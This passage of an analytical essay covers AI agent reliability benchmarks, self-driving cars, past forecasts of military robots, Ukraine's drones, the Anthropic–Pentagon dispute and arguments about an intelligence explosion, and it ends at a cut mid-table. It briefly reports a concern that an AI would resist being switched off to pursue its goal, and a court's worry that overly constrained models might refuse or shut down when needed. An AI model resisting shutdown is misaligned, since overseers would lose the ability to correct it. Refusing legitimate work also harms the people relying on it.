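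Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this ambiguity is general. When the fitted k is below 1, the risk within each task could be falling, constant or even rising. Repeating the same tasks helps to separate these possibilities, but only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. They were not in Zhao's four experiments with two openly available models. When he asked for twice as many steps, the models became less accurate even on the steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of this effect came from the models having to look things up in longer lists. An agent that can do every part of a job separately may therefore do those parts worse when given the whole job.

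Nobody knows the 99% horizon of any current agent, because the data do not determine the shape of the curve. The three curves below all have a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The first is Ord's original, and the other two also pass through the reported 80% horizon for Mythos Preview.

| Success rate | Constant risk | Weibull curve | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
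| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 3 min | 1 h 11 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 2 min | 4 min |

The last two agree closely at 90% and differ by a factor of two at 99%. Fits to the full data can differ far more. Ord reports that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and he calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

Even the 80% figures may be too high. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are roughly ten times too high, because METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. Real tasks vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Mythos Preview's horizon would then be about 20 minutes instead of three hours. The paper adds that a correction of this size delays forecasts by only about a year, because it lowers the whole trend without making it less steep.

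### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Long programming tasks are difficult for people too. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google instead collected short puzzles and visual questions that most people can answer in about a minute. They tested 18 models on 544 of them, without tools. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

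The questions come in families of four, which differ in details such as names or layout but require the same skill. To pass a family under the strictest standard, a model must answer all four questions correctly on four tries each, or sixteen times out of sixteen. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed an average of only 86% of families. Lower down, the gap widened quickly:

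| Model | Single try | Sixteen out of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated on a few questions, so it passed many more families than the roughly 70% expected if its errors had been random (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly all four times, so asking again would almost never have exposed a mistake. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly in six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

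Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these percentages do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Four people tried the original question in each family that made the final test, and 90.8% of their answers were correct, below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked the same person sixteen times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

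People and models failed on different kinds of questions, though. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. Most often, the models misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and logic, which the models nearly always got right. Someone who can solve difficult equations can normally also count the keys on a ring, so a manager who judges an AI as if it were a human employee will trust it with some tasks it gets wrong.

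The researchers also tested the effect of compute by varying how long the models reasoned before answering. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's pass rate from 55% to 98% for mathematical families, but only from 67% to 70% for visual families. Extra calculation helps a lot when a model has the right information and needs to work through it, but much less when it has misread the picture. The most powerful model was not always the most dependable, either. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon passed more families than its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon.

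### Has reliability improved more slowly than ability?

Researchers at Princeton University think so. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows its standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers tested whether an agent behaves the same way each time, still works when wording changes or tools fail, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids severe harm when it fails. They ran fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 through two sets of tasks, one in general research and one in airline customer service, five times each.

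Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Agents handled simulated technical faults well, yet many had trouble when someone rephrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Newer models did estimate their chances of success more accurately and break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

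The finding on consistency depends on an unusual definition. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds gets a consistency score of 1, and so does one that always fails. Suppose an old model fails a task five times out of five and a new one succeeds four times out of five. The score drops from 1 to 0.36, although any customer would prefer the new model. Rabanser and colleagues chose this definition to keep reliability separate from ability, and it helps show whether a test result will repeat. But agents can become more likely to do a given job correctly while the score stays flat.

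When METR published its estimate for Mythos Preview in May 2026, some people online reacted with alarm. Marcus answered with his best-known objection to METR's graph. Because it requires only 50% success, he said, it "does not address reliable performance. At all." He noted that Mythos had nearly exhausted METR's tasks only at that low standard, with plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus had already questioned the use of human working time to measure difficulty. *Humanity's First Exam* supports that complaint. On METR's curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 99.7% of one-minute tasks, but the best models fail some one-minute tasks every time.

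Marcus is right that an agent that fails half its attempts shouldn't be left unsupervised, but his objection is weaker as a claim about the trend. In the revised paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. As the horizon grows, the success rate on tasks of any fixed length must rise, unless the curve relating success to task length becomes much flatter. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks. Once that horizon reaches 16 hours, it completes between 90% and 96% of them, depending on which of the three curves is correct. Newer models have also become more dependable on Google's simple questions. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 50% of the families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 74%.

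METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it can't yet show this at 99%. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 consecutive successes. The tasks must also be nearly free of errors, because if errors make 2% of them impossible, even a perfect agent can't reach 99%.

Evidence from workplaces is less encouraging. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studies coding agents inside the company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that those agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference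 software, which runs finished models.

Based on Naam's figures, the horizon for such internal work at 80% success is only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, far below extrapolations from METR's scale. Some of this gap may come from flawed tasks. If 15% of requests are impossible because somebody forgot a password or a crucial detail, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. But employees receive bad requests too, and part of being autonomous is finding the missing detail.

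How reliable an AI system must be depends on whether someone can catch its mistakes before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Coding assistants spread quickly because programmers can test the code before using it. A self-driving car must be far more reliable because its mistakes take effect immediately.

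### The case of driverless cars

In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in 2015 that his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. In 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

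These forecasters had seen cars that already drove well most of the time. The remaining difficulty was the "long tail", the huge number of situations that are each very rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange event, and a car meets each kind once in ten million miles. It will meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. Teaching the car to handle one kind removes only a thousandth of the problem, and there is a 90% chance that this kind never comes up in a million miles of testing. The next 0.9% of driving can therefore take longer to master than the first 99%.

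A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a self-driving car can fail in a rare situation. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is usually sensible after a collision, but it dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

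Human drivers also set a higher standard than their reputation suggests. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads, or about one chance in nine million of a death on a ten-mile trip. The paper calculates how far a self-driving fleet must drive to show that it is at least as safe. If the death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a death is e^(−rm). This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/r, so the fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. The same calculation gives 300 perfect attempts to demonstrate 99% reliability on office tasks, which is a far less strict target.

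Waymo has made more progress towards that target than sceptics expected in the years after those missed dates. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on comparable roads, and about 80% fewer causing any injury, differences too large to be due to chance. The distance was too short to compare deaths, because human drivers at RAND's rate would have caused only one or two over that many miles. In February 2026 the company said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

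Compute has contributed to progress in self-driving cars. In 2025 Waymo researchers used 500,000 hours of driving data to train models that predict how cars and pedestrians will move. The models' error fell as a power law of compute, much as it does for text, and larger models also drove better in simulation. Scaling laws can therefore apply, to some extent, to physical skills. But Waymo also relies on lidar (sensors that measure distance with lasers), radar, cameras and detailed maps, and its cars operate only in areas that the company has prepared. Tesla relied mainly on cameras and on neural networks trained with data from its customers' cars. When it opened its first robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee still rode in each car.

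Waymo's cars can also send requests for help to remote staff. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. So many requests came in at once that they piled up, and cars stood still in the road until Waymo suspended the service. A service like this can fail when many cars need advice at the same time, even if each car needs it only once in thousands of miles and so seems almost fully autonomous.

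Waymo could choose its cities, map the streets and stop the service when something went wrong. Armies can seldom do these things, and an enemy will try to jam the link between the machine and anyone who could help it.

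## What became of the forecasts about military robots?

American politicians and officers were already setting dates for robot armies in 2000, and enough of those dates have passed that the forecasts can be checked. Some forecasters inferred what machines would be able to do from the speed of computers, as Moravec and Kurzweil did. Others just predicted what share of the force would be robotic by a certain year.

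### A third of the force by 2010 and 2015

In its defence act for fiscal 2001, the U.S. Congress set the armed forces two goals. A third of their deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind enemy lines, should be unmanned by 2010, and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. Both goals were only for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so the machines did not have to act independently.

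The armed forces missed both goals by a wide margin. The Pentagon gave up a joint Air Force and Navy programme for a stealthy unmanned strike aircraft in 2006, and every American bomber still carried a crew in 2010. The United States owned thousands of drones by then, but most were small reconnaissance planes that a soldier launches by hand. It had also bought thousands of ground robots to inspect and disarm roadside bombs, but it had no fleet of unmanned combat vehicles in 2015. The Army had expected to get them from a huge modernisation programme called Future Combat Systems, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009.

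The goal did encourage research on self-driving vehicles. *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015) describes two desert races held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2004 no vehicle finished the 142-mile course, and DARPA kept its $1 million prize. In 2005 a car from Stanford University completed a similar course and won $2 million. The leader of the Stanford team, Sebastian Thrun, went on to start Google's self-driving car project, so the research helped self-driving taxis more than military vehicles.

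### Van Joolen's battlefield of 2020

The most detailed early forecast came from a US Navy commander studying at the Army War College. Vincent van Joolen (2000), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on the Battlefields of 2020?*, assumed that computer speed would double every year, which makes a computer about a million times as fast after 20 years. He took one estimate of the brain's processing speed from the retina, as Moravec had, and a much higher one from microscope images of brain tissue. These gave four dates for matching the brain:

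| Estimate of the brain's speed | Supercomputer | Personal computer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ bits per second | 2005 | 2017 |
| 10¹⁹ bits per second | 2022 | 2034 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, or about 17 years of doubling. Van Joolen cautiously planned around the higher one, so the robots he imagined for 2020 had only a ten-thousandth of a human brain's processing power. They would be the size of birds, rodents or fish and would move in groups of up to a thousand or more, each led by a smarter "SMARTBOT". Some would clear mines or gather information, and others would hunt enemy forces. They would enter hostile territory first, because long-range precision weapons would make it too dangerous for people. At headquarters, a commander could switch a large computer to a mode in which it called in fire by itself.

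Supercomputers reached the forecast speed by the earliest predicted date. In 2005 IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ calculations per second, roughly comparable to van Joolen's lower figure. This did not make robots more independent, because nobody had software that could use those calculations to reproduce the behaviour of an animal, let alone a soldier.

Personal computers fell well short of Van Joolen's forecast. He measured their speed in gigahertz, and a typical desktop ran at three to five gigahertz in 2020, up from one gigahertz in 2000. If parallel calculations are counted, a high-end graphics card of 2020 was tens of thousands of times as fast as his computer, but still not a million times. Van Joolen knew that silicon chips might be approaching their limits, but he expected a new technology to replace them.

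No army sent swarms of rodent-sized robots ahead of its troops in 2020. That autumn Azerbaijan defeated Armenia with the help of drones, but people flew the most important ones by remote control. A United Nations panel later reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish drones that could attack without a data connection, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating autonomously.

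Van Joolen predicted tactics much better than dates. He expected that precision weapons would become cheap and widespread, that both sides would fight over the radio spectrum, and that robots would therefore need to continue a mission after losing their signal. All of this is true of the war in Ukraine. He also pointed out that the Navy already had an autonomous weapon, the Close-In Weapons System, which could detect, track and shoot down an incoming missile without human intervention. However, an incoming missile is an unusually easy target to identify, unlike a person walking through a village.

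### Singer's billion

P. W. Singer, a specialist in military technology at the Brookings Institution, made the boldest claim about computing power. In a September 2009 talk, reported in Bryant Jordan's *Predators?*, he said that unmanned systems would become a billion times more powerful, and that he meant the number literally. *Predators?* gives the period as "[25 years]"; the brackets indicate that Jordan added it. It also says that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years.

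A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings, since

log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 29.9.

To fit 30 doublings into 25 years, computers would have to double in power every ten months. Small changes in the doubling time make an enormous difference:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 25 years | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 30 | about 1 billion |
| 1 year | 25 | about 34 million |
| 18 months | 16.7 | about 100,000 |
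| 2 years | 12.5 | about 6,000 |

At the report's pace of doubling every two years, the claim is too high by a factor of about 170,000. Even with Kurzweil's yearly doubling, it would be too high by a factor of 30.

The bracketed period does not explain the error, because Singer (2009) had made the same claim in his own words that May, for an earlier date, in *A Defense Force of Terminators is Almost Here*. He wrote that computing power doubles "just under every two years" and that information technology would be a billion times more powerful by 2030. Doubling every two years from 2009 to 2030 would increase power only about 1,400-fold.

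Singer added that if Moore's law ran at "only a hundredth of its past pace", computers would still be a million times more powerful. But at that pace they would take about 200 years to double in power, and would improve by less than 8% by 2030. A millionfold gain takes 20 doublings and a billionfold gain takes about 30, so reaching a million requires two-thirds of the pace that gives a billion. Slowing exponential growth shrinks the exponent, which reduces the result far more than most people expect.

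Singer's evidence on the number of robots was much sounder. The American military had a handful of drones when it invaded Iraq in 2003 and more than 7,000 in 2009. Over the same period, it went from no ground robots in the invasion force to about 12,000. Singer criticised an Australian defence plan for 2030 that included 100 crewed fighter jets but only seven large drones. That criticism holds up well today and did not depend on the billion figure.

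### From chip speed to the singularity

The word "powerful" is a larger problem than the arithmetic. Singer told his audience to multiply the power of a Predator drone by a billion, but a faster computer does not give a drone more fuel, a better missile or reliable software. It also does not make a commander willing to let the drone act alone.

Danaylov (2009) extended the same reasoning to the singularity in *Dawn of the Kill-Bots*, a blog series on the armed robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. The series argued that arming machines threatened human dominance only when combined with Moore's law and other exponential trends leading towards Kurzweil's singularity. Danaylov also thought that a large enough war could delay or prevent the singularity. The series offers no evidence that bomb-disposal robots and remotely flown drones were a step towards superintelligence, and most of these machines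 had almost no ability to make decisions.

Eshelman and Derrick made a more careful version of the argument in a journal for American officers. They assumed that Moore's law would continue in the near term, but accepted that AGI and the singularity "may never come to fruition". They recommended a Pentagon working group on AI that pursues goals on its own. They worried most that an AI with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. That argument is about software and incentives, so neither Singer's mistake nor the slow progress of robots refutes it.

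### The generals' estimates

Later forecasts came from senior officers, who rarely explained how they had reached their figures. In November 2020 General Sir Nick Carter, the head of Britain's armed forces, said he suspected that an army designed for the 2030s could have 120,000 members, "of which 30,000 might be robots, who knows?" (The Independent, *Thousands of 'robot soldiers' could be fighting in British army*). This guess was almost too tentative to count as a forecast, and it can't be checked until the 2030s.

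A week earlier, the head of the British Army, General Sir Mark Carleton-Smith, had said he wanted teams of people and machines to be commonplace by 2025, according to The Defense Post's *Quarter of British Soldiers Could Be Robots By 2030s, Top General Says*. In June 2025, the British government's defence review still treated such a mix as something the army had to build.

SCMP's *Top US general predicts much of world’s armies, navies and air forces* reports that the American general Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that much of the world's armed forces would be robotic within 15 years. In July 2024, after retiring, he predicted that a quarter to a third of the US military would be robotic in ten to fifteen years, or between 2034 and 2039 (Army Times, 2024). More than twenty years earlier, Congress had wanted a third of certain military aircraft and vehicles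 to be robotic.

Milley's forecast is hard to check because he did not say what he was counting. If each drone counts as much as each person, the forecast could come true without any machines that act on their own. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, so its military would be one-third robotic once it owned 650,000 drones. Washington Monthly (2026) reports that Ukraine's yearly production of aerial drones has grown from a few thousand in 2022 to more than seven million. At that rate, Ukraine would produce 650,000 in about five weeks.

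Ukrainian Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi has made a more useful forecast, because it addresses how many soldiers robots could replace. According to the Lowy Institute, he said that units that actively use ground robots could need up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. The first deadline is weeks away. Outsiders may never learn whether he was right, because Ukraine keeps its infantry numbers secret, and the words "up to" make the forecast hard to disprove.

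### What Ukraine's ground robots do

Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all built crude ground robots nearly a century ago, but Ukraine is the first country to use them on a large scale. Its battle-management system, DELTA, records the robots' supply and evacuation missions. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) reports 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, a doubling about every four months. The monthly total reached a record 31,769 in November, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *Более 200 тысяч миссий за 11 месяцев* (2026). That is roughly one mission every 80 seconds, although growth since August had slowed to a doubling time of about nine months.

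President Volodymyr Zelensky has ordered the military to field at least 50,000 ground robots in 2026. The Milwaukee Independent quotes a Ukrainian official who expected contracts for 25,000 in the first half of the year, twice as many as in all of 2025.

Wartime figures need caution, especially those about the enemy. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's separate count was only 3,213 since 2022. Ukraine has better information about its own missions but also has reasons to publicize them.

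Most of these missions involve no shooting. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 95% of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are supply or evacuation, and 2% are combat. Trucks can't safely drive the last few miles to the front, where drones attack almost anything that moves, so robots carry ammunition, food and water forward and bring the wounded back. The amount the brigade's robots deliver each month rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later.

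Robots sometimes fight. In July 2026 an unmanned boat carried a ground robot with a machine gun to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, and the robot rolled ashore and opened fire. Earlier in the year robots had captured a Russian position. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) calls the capture a milestone but expects robots to support infantry rather than replace them for the foreseeable future. People steer most of them from a distance, and soldiers can climb, jump and wade across ground that stops wheeled and tracked robots.

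The robots are useful despite being unreliable. When a Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, Ukraine sent seven robots to fetch him. The first six were destroyed on the way, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the average number of attempts needed is 1/p, so a job that succeeds one time in seven requires sending seven machines on average. No commander would accept those odds for a human rescue team, but an army can tolerate many failures if each one loses only money and time.

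### Jamming and the last kilometre

A remotely controlled robot needs a reliable connection to its operator. Early Ukrainian ground robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, but routes now extend 15 to 20 kilometres through the most dangerous area. The robots travel at 15 kilometres per hour or less, over bad ground and with detours, so one mission can take hours. If the video link breaks, the robot may be stranded in a crater or on an open road. Bidochko reports that since mid-2026 Russia has also been jamming the frequencies used by Starlink, the satellite internet service that many of the robots depend on.

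One solution is to control the robot through a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, but the cable limits the robot's range and an explosion can cut it. The other is to let the machine do more by itself. Ukrainian forces have taken this furthest in the final approach of aerial drones. A pilot chooses a target on the screen, and the drone's computer then steers towards it, even if the signal disappears. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A hit would then take one or two drones instead of five to ten.

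LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that both armies increasingly use AI guidance and that this may make jamming ineffective. In this case, cheaper computing had the effect the early forecasters expected, because a chip that can recognise a vehicle is now cheap enough to be destroyed along with the drone.

Other tasks have remained with people. The usual division of work in 2026 is roughly this:

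| Task | Who usually does it |
|---|---|
| Following a set route and avoiding simple obstacles | The machine |
| Finding the way without GPS | The machine in some aerial drones, usually an operator on the ground |
| Spotting possible targets | The machine suggests, and an operator checks |
| Choosing a target and deciding to attack | An operator |
| Steering to a chosen target | Increasingly the machine |
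| Crossing broken or mined ground | An operator |

УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) likewise concludes that AI helps drones to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but can't yet fully replace the operator. Bidochko cites the head of Ark Robotics, which makes ground robots and their software, who estimates that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. In general, every additional drone still needs another operator.

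Fully autonomous attacks have probably happened. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), relaying a report in *New Scientist*, says that drones acting entirely on their own have killed soldiers. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the drone maker who supplied the technology, said this was a test that never led to wider use.

Choosing a target is much harder to automate than steering towards one. Suppose a drone recognises military vehicles with 99% accuracy and searches an area containing ten military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. It would correctly identify about ten military vehicles but also mistake about ten civilian ones for military, so about half of its targets would be wrong. The same drone would make very few such mistakes where almost every vehicle is military. Having an operator select each target greatly reduces the problem, provided the operator has time to look properly and does not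 simply accept the computer's suggestions.

### Technology, law or procurement?

Forecasters who missed their dates could blame regulations, cautious generals or slow purchasing instead of the technology. Supply robots help test these explanations. No law of war forbids a robot from driving itself to a trench to deliver drinking water, and Ukraine badly needs to save operators' time. Ukraine also has more than 200 manufacturers and buys new models quickly. Yet people still steer most of these robots, so the main obstacle must be technical. RAND points out that driving across a battlefield requires a great deal of computing. Doing that computing on board makes the robot more expensive and complicated, while doing it elsewhere requires a connection that the enemy is trying to break.

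Armed robots also face legal and doctrinal limits. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, but the laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, whatever weapon they use. The Pentagon's 2023 directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons either, but it requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and it adds a senior review for some systems. Britain chose a stricter rule for the robots Carter described. Gizmodo reported that some would carry weapons, but only people could fire them. Under such a rule, better technology would lead to more robots without making their weapons autonomous.

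Procurement best explains why the United States missed Congress's goal for ground vehicles. The goal required only remote control, which had existed for decades. Ukraine has since shown how much an army can do with cheap, remotely controlled machines. Bidochko writes that Future Combat Systems and its successor, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, stalled because of cost or survivability. Van Joolen had warned in 2000 that weapons took so long to buy that their computers would be obsolete on delivery. His example was the Comanche helicopter, which the Army proposed in 1983, hoped to have by 2005, and cancelled in 2004.

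The Pentagon tried to move faster with Replicator, a programme it announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 it had received only hundreds. The Pentagon then set up a separate programme for small attack drones and planned to order 30,000 in a first phase starting in February 2026. Ukraine, producing seven million a year, makes that many in less than two days. The Army has also activated an office called Mission Autonomy, which starts with a battlefield problem and works out the requirements with industry instead of specifying every detail in advance. At the office's launch, one experienced attendee asked whether this was just another reset.

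### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, a leading AI company, entered a legal dispute over the reliability of autonomous weapons. The dispute concerned large general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude, which the military was already using for intelligence analysis and planning, rather than the small programs that guide Ukrainian drones. Anthropic's contracts ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

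Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that select and attack targets with no human involvement. But he called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI more reliable. Anthropic was defending its own contract terms, but independent tests support his claim about reliability. Even the best models of late 2026 make basic mistakes about where things are in a picture.

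The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful uses the military could make of a product. It did not argue that Claude was ready to choose targets, and according to Fortune (2026), its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept this, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

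The courts have disagreed about whether that was legal. Hegseth had used two laws, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down his action under one of them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld his action under the other law by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

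Both sides were worried about reliability. Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack when it should not, and Hegseth feared that a model would stop when it was needed. Making a model quicker to refuse reduces the first risk but increases the second, unless the model also gets better at telling when it should refuse. The judges had to decide only whether the government had acted lawfully, so they did not settle how often a model like Claude would choose the wrong target.

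## Could AI that improves AI set off an explosion?

Computers got faster roughly on schedule, but most of the robots forecasters expected did not arrive, because people still had to work out the software. In an intelligence explosion, AI would take over that work. I. J. Good stated the idea in a few sentences in 1965. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned it into a formal argument, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

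### Chalmers's three premises

Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.

Chalmers defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step towards it and decades for each of the others. Each of his premises is conditional on there being no "defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest.

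He gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the AI. Having babies reliably creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve that method until it produces something far smarter. Computer programs and training methods, by contrast, nearly always leave room for improvement.

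Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Chalmers supports it with his "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and enough such steps lead to superintelligence.

He also describes how this could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even after infinitely many generations, the machines would be only about 21% more intelligent than the people who started the process.

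Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expected gains to grow rather than shrink. His evidence was that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. He thought the process was more likely to stop because people or machines chose not to continue it.

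### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He objects to the assumption that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours.

Many things grow that way for a while and then slow down. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Growth began to slow within about a decade, and the date has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive.

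Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put vastly more into research as its productivity fell by a factor of 18. Using AI to do the research would not remove this problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject rather than the researcher.

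A third objection concerns bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can be made infinitely fast and the rest can't be improved, the whole algorithm becomes only ten times as fast. Improving hardware also requires mines, factories and power plants, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could speed up together.

Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. This objection is weaker, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon has since grown that way. But Chalmers had already admitted that his argument can succeed or fail depending on the scale used to measure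 intelligence. A better measure is how much AI research a system can do.

Thorstad's reply to the Turing example is convincing. The example is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anybody had used up the easy ideas. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been just as intelligent without being able to design a computer, and his machines could not design anything. Chalmers therefore gives little reason to believe the proportionality thesis, though he shows that an explosion is possible if it holds. Thorstad shows that returns to research diminish, but not that they diminish fast enough to prevent an explosion.

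### A simple model

A short piece of mathematics shows how fast is fast enough. Let C be all the research effort that has gone into AI so far, and suppose that

capability = C^r.

The exponent r is the number of times capability doubles when accumulated effort doubles once. If AI does the research, the effort added each year is proportional to capability, so

dC/dt = k × C^r,

where k is a constant. At r = 1 the solution is ordinary exponential growth. For any other r it is

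C^(1−r) = C₀^(1−r) − (r − 1)kt,

where C₀ is the effort accumulated at the start. If r is greater than 1, the right-hand side falls to zero at a definite time, and at that moment C is infinite. If r is less than 1, C keeps growing, but ever more slowly in percentage terms.

The time needed to double C is proportional to C^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose that r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and the total for all of them is

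12 / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 41 months.

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, so the second takes nearly 15 months and the tenth takes six and a half years.

| r | First ten doublings of C | All doublings | Gain in capability after ten |
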